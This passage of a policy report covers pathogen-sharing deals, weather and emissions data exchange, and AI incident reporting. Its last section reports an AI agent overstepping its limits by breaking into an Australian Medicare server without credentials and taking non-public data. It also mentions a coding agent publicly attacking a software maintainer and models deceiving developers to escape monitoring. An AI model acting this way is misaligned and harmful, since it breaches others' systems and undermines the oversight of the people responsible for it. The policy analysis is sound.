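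For catastrophic risk, speed and early warning are stronger arguments for bilateral deals. Governments have spent years negotiating PABS, while the Nigerian specimen agreement took effect 30 days after signature. The deals could also affect whether a government reports an outbreak. In the reporting model, punishment alone persuaded a government to report only when it exceeded three times the trade loss. Losing most of its HIV funding could be a penalty on that scale. Live access to surveillance data would also make an unreported outbreak more likely to be discovered.

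That threat works only if governments believe the United States would stop paying for treatment during an outbreak. Cullinan recounts a leaked State Department memo that proposed showing a willingness to "publicly take support away from Zambia on a massive scale", so the threat may be credible. It also threatens patients, who could lose their treatment. The model specimen agreement also does not stop the United States from restricting travel from a country that reports an outbreak, as it did with Uganda during the 2026 Ebola outbreak.

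Critics doubt that Uganda's consent was free. Frank Ssekamwa, a Ugandan lawyer, summed up the alternative for ProPublica: "If you don't take it, you're going to die." Uganda gains a great deal compared with receiving nothing, but it has accepted new demands for less money than it used to receive. Its American health funding will be 45% lower by 2030 than when President Trump returned to office. Washington can answer that no country has a right to American aid, but patients who depend on American-funded HIV drugs cannot easily do without them while governments bargain. In Zambia, for example, the United States paid for 84% of the HIV programme in 2024.

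The privacy objection applies even if Uganda agreed freely. Someone who combines anonymised records with other data can sometimes identify the patients, and disclosure of HIV or an abortion can lead to discrimination or violence. Uganda's agreement requires the United States to report a breach promptly, but by then it may be impossible to recover the data. Other agreements offer less protection. Human Rights Watch's *Human rights assessment of the 2025 2026 US bilateral health agreements* (2026) found that Mozambique, Rwanda and Liberia had promised "any data" that the United States requested to check compliance with its abortion funding rules, without explicit privacy safeguards.

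### Which demands does pandemic risk justify?

The risk of a pandemic is a reason to require countries to report unusual outbreaks within a day and to share the first sequences and specimens within a few days, since little else can replace them. It is also a reason to make the requirement long-lasting, because nobody knows when the next outbreak will come. The 25-year term in the Zambian draft is therefore easier to defend for outbreak reports than for other data, although it is hard to see why a country should stay bound for two decades after the funding ends.

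Checking compliance with abortion rules has nothing to do with pandemics. Donors have a legitimate reason to monitor HIV treatment and medicine stocks, but they can do this with totals, stock records and visits to a sample of clinics. They do not need continuous access to a whole country's patient records, or access that outlasts the funding, as in Uganda and Kenya.

Routine records might reveal a new disease before anyone recognises it, but daily counts of fevers or deaths by district would show most of the same signal without exposing individual patients. Full records might not have helped an American analyst much with Ebola in the DRC in 2026, because they would have contained the same mistaken diagnoses of malaria and typhus. At best, the analyst would have seen an unexplained rise in those diagnoses.

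### How separate deals could weaken a common bargain

The South Centre's *The US Bilateral Specimen Sharing Agreement in the Proposed PEPFAR MOUs* (2025) argues that companies have less reason to sign the binding contracts African governments want from PABS if they can get pathogens from the US government.

The invented company in the PABS example would lose $1.5 billion by signing and $500 million for each month it waited for a virus. If refusing meant a four-month delay, it would lose $2 billion, so it would sign. But if it had a 30% chance of getting the virus promptly through Washington, its expected loss from refusing would fall to $1.4 billion, and it would not sign. Any chance above 25% would make the expected loss from refusing smaller than the loss from signing.

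One willing supplier can be enough for this approach to work. The 11 known specimen agreements cover about a fifth of Africa's 54 countries. If an outbreak reached four randomly chosen African countries, the chance that at least one had an agreement would be about 61%. Real outbreaks do not spread at random, but the signatories include Nigeria, Ethiopia and the DRC, three of the continent's four most populous countries.

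The texts could also create conflicting duties. Under both the model and the Nigerian agreement, taking part in a multilateral system "shall not prejudice" compliance with the bilateral deal. If PABS let Nigeria release specimens only to users who had accepted the PABS terms, Nigeria would still have promised the specimens to the United States, which could pass them to companies that had not accepted those terms.

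Countries negotiating alone have already ended up with uneven terms. Of the seven specimen agreements that Public Citizen compared, three offered better benefits than the model agreement, and only two required the United States to credit the supplying country. Secrecy probably contributed, because a government that cannot see its neighbour's agreement does not know what it could ask for. After the public outcry in Kenya, some later signatories obtained more safeguards and agreements that expired sooner.

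There is little evidence so far that the deals have broken the common African position. More than 80% of the African group reportedly endorsed its PABS proposal in July 2026, when many members had already signed with the United States. The published disputes in the PABS talks mainly divide developing countries from Europe and other wealthy states. Patnaik (2026), in *A Closer Look*, reports that governments were still holding informal consultations in early December. The deals may have strengthened support for PABS by showing countries what they can expect when they negotiate alone. Until PABS contracts exist, no one can test whether companies will use the American route to avoid them.

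One advantage of the bilateral deals over PABS is that they offer products specifically to the country that supplied the specimen. That could encourage individual governments to share, if the commitment to provide those products were firmer than "best efforts".

But the deals leave gaps as a warning system. Seven of the DRC's nine neighbours had signed MOUs by October 2026, up from four in the spring, but the Central African Republic and the Republic of the Congo had not. Of the seven, only Uganda and Rwanda are known to have specimen agreements.

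Public Citizen suggests that African signatories jointly seek the same amendments and share sequences through common databases instead of sending them directly to the United States. The model agreement allows them to share sequences through a public database, but they must still provide physical specimens if the United States asks for them.

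## How are weather observations and emissions data shared and checked?

Governments send each other air-pressure readings every hour, free of charge, even though they bargain over virus samples. Climate policy requires both these readings and figures for each country's greenhouse gas emissions. Governments report their emissions every year or two, often late, and let other countries check the figures only within narrow limits.

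### From a weather station to the forecast and back

A weather system moving at 40 km an hour covers almost 1,000 km in a day. A five-day forecast for Warsaw can therefore depend on today's weather off Newfoundland, nearly 5,000 km to the west. For longer forecasts, the computer model has to start from the state of the atmosphere over the whole planet, and no country can take all the measurements itself. Satellites supply most of the data, but they measure surface pressure poorly, and forecasters use ground readings to correct the satellites' errors.

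Suppose an automatic station near Niamey, the capital of Niger, measures air pressure at noon. Niger's weather service puts the reading into a standard format and releases it through the information system of the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN agency for weather, climate and water. Under WMO's technical standard, a label on each dataset shows whether access is open or the owner may control it. Large forecasting centres, such as the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, can download the reading within minutes.

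The centre already has an estimate of the pressure at Niamey from its previous forecast, and it combines the two. In the simplest version, f is the typical error of the forecast and r is the typical error of the reading:

new estimate = forecast + w × (reading − forecast), where w = f² / (f² + r²)

If the forecast is 1,008 hectopascals with a typical error of 2, and the reading is 1,004 with a typical error of 1, then w is 0.8 and the new estimate is 1,004.8. Its typical error is about 0.9, less than half the forecast's. Weather centres do this for millions of readings at once, so the Niamey reading also improves the estimates for places around it. Without that reading, the model would start from 1,008, and the error would spread to its later forecasts for other countries.

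The comparison also helps check the observations. If a barometer reads 5 hectopascals too high, its readings will differ from the forecast and from those of neighbouring stations day after day, and the centres can alert the country that owns it. A government would find it hard to fake pressure readings for long, and has little reason to try.

The centre then sends its forecast back through the same exchange, and forecasters in Niamey use it to warn of storms. Niger gets forecasts from a supercomputer it could not afford, in return for sharing readings it needed anyway.

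### From Resolution 40 to the 2021 policy

In the 1990s, countries disagreed over the free exchange of weather data. Several European weather services were selling data to companies, and they feared that private competitors would get the same data free through the exchange and undercut them. The United States gave its data away. WMO's members compromised in 1995 with Resolution 40, which made "essential" data available to everyone without charge or conditions but let a country restrict the commercial reuse of its "additional" data abroad. Later resolutions covered river and climate data.

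In October 2021, members replaced all of these with a single policy. WMO had 193 member states and territories at the time. The policy still has two tiers, now called core and recommended data, but it covers more fields. It makes satellite data core where the satellites' operators agree, and the forecasting centres' global forecasts are core too, so Niger has a claim to what it gets back. The text that WMO (2021) approved includes these categories:

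| Field | Core: members "shall" share freely | Recommended: members "should" share, with conditions if they wish |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | Readings from the basic global network, agreed satellite data, global forecasts | Readings from regional networks |
| Rivers and lakes | Readings from reference stations, which members had yet to choose | Other readings that national water services need |
| Air composition | Ozone, greenhouse gases and other pollutants | The same data, if the originator's rules require a licence |
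| Oceans | Temperature, salinity and other physical readings from coordinated networks | Acidity, chlorophyll and biological data |

Researchers and teachers should get even the recommended data free for non-commercial work. *The new WMO Unified Data Policy*, from the Global Ocean Observing System, notes that ocean data had never been explicitly included before.

The policy is less binding than its use of "shall" suggests. WMO (2023) explains that the policy does not in principle create new duties by itself, because the specific obligations are in WMO's technical regulations, which members update separately. The policy also recognises that governments which have "done their utmost" may still choose how, and how much, to share. It warns that "without reciprocity, international data exchange cannot be sustained", but it sets no penalty for failing to share.

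River data is the weakest part of the system, because an upstream country can use it as leverage over countries downstream. Air pressure data gives no country comparable leverage. In 2017, during a military standoff on their border, India said that China had stopped sending flood-season readings from the Brahmaputra. China blamed work on its measuring stations, though Bangladesh, further downstream, reportedly still received the data. The readings resumed in 2018.

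### How many stations are enough?

Until recently, each country largely decided which readings to share. The Global Basic Observing Network, whose rules took effect in 2023, sets a common minimum. On land, a country must have surface stations no more than 200 km apart and report hourly on pressure, temperature, humidity, wind, rain or snowfall, and snow depth. A country with a denser network must share readings from stations no more than 100 km apart. Every country must also launch weather balloons twice a day from sites no more than 500 km apart, to measure temperature, humidity and wind up to a height of about 24 km.

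At a spacing of 200 km, each station covers about 40,000 square kilometres. Niger, with 1.27 million square kilometres, therefore needs about 32 surface stations. It also needs five balloon sites, which would launch 3,650 balloons a year. Germany could meet the surface requirement with nine stations and has far more. Forecasting centres can count the readings they receive, so WMO can tell within days, without inspections, which countries fall short. Many do, mostly because they lack money and staff. Members adjusted the spacing rule for small islands and made participation voluntary in areas beyond any country's jurisdiction, such as the high seas, according to the 2024 amendments to WMO's observing manual (WMO, 2023).

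*The Value of Surface-based Meteorological Observation Data* (Kull and colleagues, 2021), a study for the World Bank, WMO and the UK's Met Office, gives the best-known estimate of what the readings are worth. It puts the benefits of weather prediction at $162 billion a year or more, mainly from limiting disaster losses and from helping farmers, energy companies and transport. Meeting the basic network's requirements would add over $5 billion a year, about 3% of that. These organisations have an interest in a high estimate, and the result depends on assumptions about how people act on forecasts. But even if the $5 billion figure is much too high, the extra stations would still be worth their cost, which is far lower.

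WMO's 2021 policy similarly argues that the benefits of sharing data far outweigh the income a weather service gives up by not selling the data. That is true for a country as a whole, but not necessarily for a weather service whose finance ministry expects it to earn money.

### Argo floats in coastal states' waters

Argo is an international programme of about 4,000 robotic ocean floats. Each float drifts at a depth of about 1,000 metres. Every ten days it sinks to 2,000 metres, measures temperature and salinity on its way up, and sends the results by satellite. Anyone can download the data, usually within a day. The floats are the main source of evidence on how much heat the upper ocean is absorbing.

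Ocean floats can't steer, so some drift into waters where a coastal state has legal rights. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, scientists normally need a state's consent for marine research in its exclusive economic zone, which can extend 370 km from the coast. A float drifting straight across such a zone at 5 km a day would take about 74 days and collect seven sets of measurements. Governments have never agreed whether collecting these measurements is research that needs consent or routine observation, like a weather report from a passing ship.

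Coastal states have some practical reasons for concern about the data that floats collect. Temperature and salinity affect how sound travels under water, so measuring them can help navies hide or find submarines. Newer floats also measure oxygen and chlorophyll, which can help show where fish are likely to be.

Governments agreed on working rules without settling the legal question. In 1999 the Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission, UNESCO's ocean body, decided that coastal states must be told in advance about floats that might enter their waters. Guidelines from 2008 added that a state may ask operators not to publish data from its zone that bear directly on natural resources. WMO's policy makes a similar distinction, classing most physical readings as core data and chlorophyll as only recommended. WMO members also agreed that the policy must be consistent with the law of the sea.

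Data from a drifting float are shared unless a state objects, whereas a virus sample under the Nagoya Protocol stays where it is until a state agrees. A slow or understaffed ministry therefore delays the virus sample but not the ocean data. Making sharing the default would be harder for viruses, because a company can make a vaccine from one.

### How a country calculates its emissions

No instrument measures a country's total emissions. Instead, officials multiply an activity, such as tonnes of coal burned, by an emission factor, which is the average amount of gas released per unit of activity. The result is a national inventory. For an invented country with three sources, it might look like this:

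| Source | Activity | Emission factor | Emissions | In tonnes of CO2 equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power stations | 1 million tonnes of coal | 2.4 tonnes of CO2 per tonne | 2.4 million tonnes of CO2 | 2,400,000 |
| Dairy farming | 500,000 cows | 0.1 tonnes of methane per cow | 50,000 tonnes of methane | 1,400,000 |
| Gas production | 2,000 wells | 5 tonnes of methane per well | 10,000 tonnes of methane | 280,000 |
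| Total | | | | 4,080,000 |

The last column counts a tonne of methane as 28 tonnes of CO2, the usual conversion for warming over a century. Methane leaves the air within about a decade, so most of its warming effect comes early. Over 20 years it is about 80 times as powerful as CO2, according to UNRIC's *AI helping UN detect methane emissions* (2026), a press release from the UN's information centre for western Europe.

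The method works well for coal, because burning coal releases the carbon in it and governments keep records of fuel sales, but it works badly for leaks. Using an average factor means assuming that wells are roughly alike, when a few faulty ones can release more than all the others together. If one of the 2,000 wells leaked 2 tonnes an hour for a year, it would release about 17,500 tonnes, and the country's true emissions from gas production would be nearly three times the official figure, even if nobody had lied. Countries can use default factors from the UN's climate science panel or better ones from their own measurements, and the poorest countries tend to use the defaults.

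### The Paris reports and the argument at Copenhagen

The Paris Agreement requires countries to submit a transparency report every two years. It contains the country's greenhouse gas inventory and describes progress towards its climate target. Wealthy countries also report the money and technology they provide to others, and developing countries should report what they need and receive. Sections on climate impacts and adaptation are voluntary. The poorest countries and small island states may choose when to report.

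A team of experts from other countries then reviews the report. They check whether it follows the common rules, ask the government questions and suggest improvements. They are not allowed to judge whether the country's target is ambitious enough or its policies adequate, and they have no right to enter a power station or gas field. Afterwards, the country answers questions from other governments in an open session.

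These limits go back to the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference. The United States wanted outside checks on the cuts China was promising, and President Obama said an agreement without accountability would be "empty words on a page". China objected that outside verification would infringe its sovereignty. Under the compromise, developing countries would do their own checks on the measures they funded and report every two years, with "international consultations and analysis" that respected national sovereignty. A year later in Cancún, governments specified that the process would be non-intrusive and non-punitive.

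Article 13 of the Paris Agreement repeats that language almost word for word but applies it to everyone. China kept the limits it had demanded. The United States got a system in which China reports under broadly the same rules as wealthy countries, which it had not managed at Copenhagen. The cost was that nobody can enforce it. The agreement's compliance committee can take up the case of a country that fails to report, but UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026) reaffirms its "non-adversarial and non-punitive nature". (UNFCCC is the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, whose secretariat runs the system.)

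### Who has reported

The first reports were due by 31 December 2024. *Assessing the first Biennial Transparency Reports submitted to the UNFCCC* (Pingault and Martius, 2025) found that eight weeks later, 105 parties had filed and 90 had not. The convention classifies all 90 as developing countries. The figure of 105 slightly overstates how many parties reported, because it counts the European Union and each of its 27 members separately. Counting them as one party gives 78.

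More reports came in slowly. Transparency Partnership's *Transparency Outlook* counts 130 by early 2026, 88 of them from developing countries. By 5 June, developing countries had filed only 91, according to UNFCCC's *Experience and challenges related to implementing Article 13 of the Paris Agreement* (2026). UNFCCC (2026) counted 157 developing countries that had ever filed a climate report of any kind, so about two in five of them had not filed this one 17 months after the deadline. Some of those had no firm obligation to file. Many governments said they had relied on foreign consultants and a few trained staff, which suggests that the delay was due more to limited capacity than to secrecy.

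Reviewing takes time as well. More than 300 experts completed 50 reviews in 2024 and 2025, according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *Country reviews strengthen global climate transparency*. UNFCCC's *BTR review newsletter* (2025) shows that experts had completed 40 reviews by the end of September 2025, but the secretariat had published only 11 of the reports. Only 12 parties went through the open question sessions that year. Lead reviewers concluded that shared guidance had made the reviews better and more consistent, though they were assessing their own work (UNFCCC, 2026).

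The second round of biennial transparency reports is due on 31 December 2026. By 20 May, about 40 parties, nearly all of them industrialised countries, had filed inventories for it, but UNFCCC's *Second Biennial Transparency Reports* listed no complete report. Colombia filed the first complete report on 8 August. UNFCCC's *Colombia becomes first country to submit its second Biennial Transparency Report* (2026) presents this as proof that the system "is working as intended", but one country's report is weak evidence for that. A better test will be how many of the countries that missed the first deadline by a year or more also miss the second.

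### Measuring emissions from outside

Methane absorbs sunlight at particular infrared wavelengths. A satellite that measures the light reflected from the ground can therefore detect a cloud of methane by the light that is missing, and estimate how much gas it contains. To turn that into a rate of leakage, analysts need the wind speed:

leak rate = mass of methane in the plume × wind speed / length of the plume

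If a plume 2 km long contains 500 kg of methane and the wind is blowing at 3 metres a second, the source is releasing 0.75 kg a second, or 2.7 tonnes an hour. If the wind is actually blowing at 4 metres a second, the source is releasing 3.6 tonnes an hour. Wind is often the largest source of error in these estimates. A single image can't show whether the leak lasted an hour or a year, and clouds, darkness and water can hide it. Satellites that scan the whole world usually miss leaks much smaller than a tonne an hour, though instruments that look at one site can detect smaller ones.

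Carbon dioxide emissions are harder to detect, because a power station adds only slightly to the large amount already in the air. Independent groups therefore mostly compile their own inventories from other evidence. EDGAR, a database run by the European Commission's research centre, uses the same method for every country. Climate TRACE, a coalition of research groups and companies, estimates individual plants' emissions, partly from satellite images of their steam and heat.

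Scientists can also estimate emissions by measuring the concentration of a gas at several stations and using a model of the winds to calculate where it came from. The United Kingdom and Switzerland publish such estimates alongside their official inventories. In 2018 American scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas that damages the ozone layer and also warms the climate, had been rising since about 2012, although no country was reporting new production. The following year, an international team used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half of the increase to eastern China. China took enforcement action, and emissions fell. The countries that ran the stations did not need China's consent to measure the gas, because the wind had carried it across the border.

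### How far apart are the official and observed figures?

The largest known gap between reported and estimated emissions is in methane. In 2025 the International Energy Agency (IEA), an organisation of mostly wealthy energy-importing countries, estimated that the energy sector's methane emissions were about 80% higher than the total countries reported to the UN (quoted in Nucleation Capital's *IEA's Global Methane Tracker 2025*). The gap was narrowest in Europe, where countries report regularly and some producers measure their emissions.

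Some countries' latest inventories were years old, and default emission factors miss the worst leaks, so the 80% isn't a measure of dishonesty. The IEA's own figure is also an estimate, based partly on satellites and partly on inference. Its *Global Methane Tracker 2026* (2026) attributes around 70% of the 124 million tonnes of methane from fossil fuels in 2025 to ten countries. It rates the availability of the data behind its figures as "moderate" for the United States, "limited" for six others, including China, and "none" for Russia, Venezuela and Indonesia.

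The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) found in October 2026 that more than half of the world's oil and gas production lacked credible methane measurements, according to RTL Lëtzebuerg's *Méi schiedlech wéi Kuelendioxid* (2026). UNEP's reporting programme for companies covers 43% of production, up from 42% a year earlier. Even in Australia, a wealthy country, only 21% of the oil and gas industry met the highest reporting standard, according to The Queenslander's *Gas industry urged to pull ’emergency brake’ on warming* (2026).

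The gaps are smaller for CO2 from fuel, but even a small percentage can still matter because total emissions are so large. In 2015 China raised its figures for past coal use, by as much as 17% for some years. The correction came from China's own statisticians rather than from satellite data, after a census found that earlier figures had missed many small businesses.

National inventories and scientists' global models disagree about forests by several billion tonnes of CO2 a year, mainly because governments count the natural growth of managed forests as their own contribution and the models don't. More monitoring would not close this gap, because the inventories and models define the human contribution differently.

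### Who acts on methane alerts?

Since 2023, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) has sent governments and companies free satellite alerts about large methane leaks through its Methane Alert and Response System. The system combines data from more than 30 satellite instruments. Software looks for likely plumes, and an analyst checks each one before UNEP sends an alert. According to the UN Regional Information Centre (UNRIC), the software found 80% to 85% of the confirmed leaks before an expert had looked.

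By June 2026 UNEP had sent more than 5,000 alerts about leaks to 33 countries, and the response rate was 13% (UNEP, 2026). A response means that someone investigated the leak and told UNEP what they found, whether or not it was repaired. *Plug the leaks* (Down To Earth, 2025) reported that the rate rose from 1% to 12% in the year to October 2025. Over the next eight months it rose by only one percentage point. UNEP wants countries to answer 80% of alerts by 2030, and so far ten countries do.

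UNEP's director, Inger Andersen, argues that inaction is "a choice", not an oversight, since everyone can now see the leaks. But New Energy World quotes UNEP as saying that low response rates point to technical barriers in some countries and a lack of priority in others. A ministry may not know who operates a well, or may have no legal power to make the operator answer. IEA's *Responding to Satellite Notifications from the Methane Alert and Response System* suggests that an official identify the operator, who then finds and fixes the source or makes a plan to do so. The official checks the operator's answer and reports to UNEP. The whole process should take 30 days for the most urgent leaks and 90 for the least urgent, but these deadlines aren't binding.

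When people do respond, the results can be large. An alert in Algeria led to the repair of a leak that had lasted for decades. UNEP compares the short-term benefit to taking half a million cars off the road each year. By November 2026, UNEP had confirmed action on 46 major sources in 13 countries, according to Sustainability Online's *Action to address methane emissions continues to accelerate* (2026). That is under 1% of the number of alerts, which understates the response because one source can set off many alerts.

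A fairer comparison is by weight. UNEP's *Curbing greenhouse gas emissions* reports that at least 19 leaks repaired after alerts in 2025 had together released 1,200 tonnes of methane a day. Over a full year, that would be 438,000 tonnes, which is a lot for so few repairs but only about 0.35% of methane emissions from fossil fuels.

### Why observations flow more freely

The condition for reporting an outbreak, h + qR > (1 − q)L, helps to explain the difference. For a pressure reading, the loss L is close to zero, because nobody blames Niger for low pressure or bans its exports over it. The help h is a better forecast the same day, since the forecast for Niger is worse without its own readings. Sharing is therefore worthwhile even if no one would notice a refusal.

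Reporting emissions can reveal that a government has broken a promise, and it may lead to pressure for deeper cuts or deter buyers of the country's gas. In return, the government mostly receives advice on preparing its next report. The benefit, a more stable climate, comes decades later and goes to every country, whether or not it reported.

Weather observations become harder to share when sharing them poses a security risk. China's security ministry announced in 2023 that it had found hundreds of unauthorised weather stations sending data abroad, some of them near military sites. River readings and data on fish stocks are sensitive for similar reasons. How sensitive data is therefore depends less on its type than on what somebody else could do with it.

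In the outbreak example, raising the chance of exposure, q, to 0.9 was enough to get a government to report. Satellites have already pushed q close to 1 for large methane leaks under clear skies, yet 87% of alerts still go unanswered. The model did not include the effort of replying, which is tiny compared with the losses from a trade ban but decides the outcome here. Once a leak is public, the government suffers any loss from exposure whether or not it answers, so it will answer only if the help and the penalty together, h + R, exceed that effort. Almost the only penalty is that UNEP publishes which alerts have had a reply. The main reward is the gas saved, and the IEA estimates that companies could avoid more than 35 million tonnes of methane emissions a year at no net cost. But that reward goes to the company that sells the gas, while the ministry has to deal with the alert.

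Importing countries could give producers more reason to measure their emissions. From 2030, the European Union's methane regulation will require imported oil, gas and coal to meet a limit on methane released per unit of fuel, so a producer that can't document its emissions risks losing a large market. The rule should most affect gas exporters that depend on Europe. It gives China, the largest emitter, much less reason to measure more, because most of China's methane comes from mines whose coal it burns at home.

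## What information about dangerous AI do governments exchange?

Satellites can find a large methane leak without the operator's help, but no comparable instrument lets a government see what an AI model can do or what it has done on a company's servers. Governments mostly have to learn this from the company, from a victim who notices something wrong, or from another government that has been told by either.

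### What would governments need to know?

A government trying to protect its population from an AI system developed abroad would want five kinds of information:

| Information | Who usually has it first | What another government could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents | The developer or the victim | Limit the damage and look for other victims |
| Near misses, which could have caused serious harm but did not | The developer or an organisation using the system | Fix the same weakness at home |
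| Dangerous capabilities found in testing | The developer or a government institute that tests models | Strengthen defences before the model's release |
| Theft of model weights | The developer | Prepare for misuse of a model that nobody can recall |
| Security flaws that a model has found or used | The developer or a security researcher | Repair the affected software |

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model and try to remove its safeguards.

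Companies hold most of the information about dangerous AI because they run the models and keep the logs. If a model gives someone instructions for making a nerve agent, the developer can see the conversation but not what the user does next. The police may later find a laboratory without knowing that a model was involved. Gomez, Harré and colleagues call this "detection asymmetry" in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (2026) and note that developers, who see the danger first, have the least incentive to report it.

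Developers also have commercial reasons for secrecy. Test results and incident logs can reveal how a company trained a model or what it will release next, and a company that does not take reasonable steps to guard a trade secret may lose legal protection for it. A warning may also prompt a rival to speed up, as in Ding's model. Security also limits sharing, because a full account of how a model helped a tester design a pathogen could help somebody else design one. The government receiving the account may be a rival or unable to protect the information from hackers.

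A warning can often be useful without revealing these secrets. The owner of a hacked server needs to know which flaw to repair and what the intruder accessed or changed, but not how the developer trained the model.

### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, was researching medical spending. It lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. It found a way to run commands on the portal's server without an account or password, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

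Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which a minister tabled in parliament in November.

| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| Internal record to OpenAI's email to Australia | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| Email to the prime minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

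OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, so it may have known about it for more than 29 days before sending the email. It discovered the breach during a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". For more than half of the three months, the company had evidence of the breach in its logs but apparently did not know about it.

The email went to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff saw it about 36 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox. They started to validate it after the weekend and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach only after nine days. A contact point that AI companies could reach at any time, like the one each country keeps for WHO, could have prevented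 most of that delay at little expense.

Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the Medicare breach public in a speech at the UN. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that the breach may have extended to three other government systems. Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken “way too long” to reveal it, according to *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI* (Kobie, 2026).

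OpenAI might have been able to stay silent. Services Australia had apparently noticed nothing in the 83 days before the email, and in the reporting model, companies have less reason to report when exposure is unlikely. OpenAI may have reported the breach because it wanted the flaw repaired, or because it expected the story to come out anyway, since any employee who knew could have told a journalist or a regulator. If employees' knowledge raises the chance of exposure, legal protection for whistleblowers would make companies more likely to report.

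### Reporting rules in the European Union and California

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 require developers of the most capable models to report some incidents. The EU also has a voluntary code of practice that explains how a company can comply with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it.

| Rule | Deadline | Who receives the report | May it go to a foreign government? |
|---|---|---|---|
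| AI Act | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Yes, under a confidentiality agreement |
| EU code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the incident | The same | The same |
| SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California's Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, a suitable authority such as the police | The law does not provide for it |

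Under the AI Act, a serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of four outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Under the code, a company has two days to file a first report on disrupted infrastructure, five on a serious cybersecurity breach, ten on a death and 15 on most other serious harm. It then has to send updates and a final report. Separate rules in the act require reports on high-risk uses of AI, such as in medical devices, to go to national authorities.

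SB 53 covers "critical safety incidents". These include harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. They also include theft of model weights or loss of control over a model, if harm results. The only kind that developers must report even if nobody has been harmed is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring. This counts only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

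The EU and California both collect some information on dangerous capabilities before an incident. Companies that follow the EU code give the AI Office a report on each new model's risks and test results. Large developers in California must regularly send the state a summary of any catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models.

The European Commission may share confidential information with regulators abroad if they have signed an agreement to protect it, but is not required to. California's emergency office may pass reports to the federal government, other state agencies, the governor and the legislature, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. Foreign governments are not on that list. An Australian official would therefore depend on California choosing to send a report to the federal government, and on someone there deciding to forward it.

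### Did any duty require earlier notice?

SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report the Medicare breach. Nobody was killed or injured, and the public accounts describe an agent attacking an outside server, not deceiving its developer. The EU code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches is a closer fit, but the AI Act regulates models for the European market, and it is doubtful that the Act covers an internal agent's attack on an Australian server. Even if both laws had applied, OpenAI would have reported to authorities in California and the EU and could still have left the Australian government uninformed.

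Australian law puts most of its notification duties on the organisation that suffers a breach. Organisations that hold personal information must give notice of a breach that is likely to cause serious harm, and operators of critical infrastructure must report the most serious cyber incidents within 12 hours of learning of them. Services Australia could not report a breach it had not noticed, and the agent does not seem to have taken personal information. The duty to warn in the *Corfu Channel* case binds states, and nothing in the published timeline suggests that the American government knew before Australia did. No one therefore had a clear legal duty to tell Australia sooner.

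With a deadline running from 12 August, the email would have been sent 14 days earlier under California's 15-day limit, 24 days earlier under the EU code's five-day limit, and 26 days earlier under the 72-hour limit in New York's RAISE Act. None of these limits would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach. To shorten that period, a law would have to require developers to monitor their agents while they run, or at least to search the logs within days. The Australian government hopes to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027, which could include both a monitoring duty and a duty to notify the affected country.

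### When should a report be due?

Gomez and colleagues designed a procedure for deciding which AI incidents need an international response, and then applied it to ten cases. It has eight criteria:

1. Did AI help to cause the incident?
2. Do existing rules exclude it, as they often exclude military uses?
3. Did it involve help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, theft of model weights, or the developer's loss of control?
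4. Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents?
5. What kind of harm has occurred, and is it severe?
6. Does containing it require international coordination?
7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that reveals a weakness in other systems or countries?

A yes to the third question leads to immediate escalation, even if no one has been harmed. Severe harm that spreads across borders also leads to escalation, which means that countries need to coordinate. Less severe incidents with a wider lesson produce an alert, and the procedure discards the rest.

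Five of the ten incidents led to escalation: a state-backed hacking campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code, mass production of sexual deepfakes with the chatbot Grok, psychological harm to chatbot users, a Russian influence campaign, and a network of websites that planted Russian propaganda in AI training data. Two led to alerts. In one, security researchers got into the exposed database of Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes. In the other, a coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work. The other three were discarded: an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, military targeting systems, and OpenAI's alleged failure to alert the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting.

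The most important finding for catastrophic risk is that some laws require reports only after harm is confirmed. Suppose a thief copies a model's weights in January and someone uses them in an attack in August. As Gomez and colleagues read SB 53, the theft becomes reportable only after the attack, when other governments have lost seven months of preparation time. All four of the AI Act's outcomes also require harm to have already occurred, with a partial exception for fundamental rights. The EU code appears to reduce this gap, because its five-day category explicitly includes the theft of model weights.

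Gomez and colleagues would require reports before harm occurs only when three conditions are met: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both the danger and its results. They compare this with the duty to notify WHO of even one smallpox case. The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because a laboratory can confirm smallpox, while two engineers may reasonably disagree about whether an agent that ignored an instruction was out of control. A vague reporting trigger could lead to no reports or to too many minor ones.

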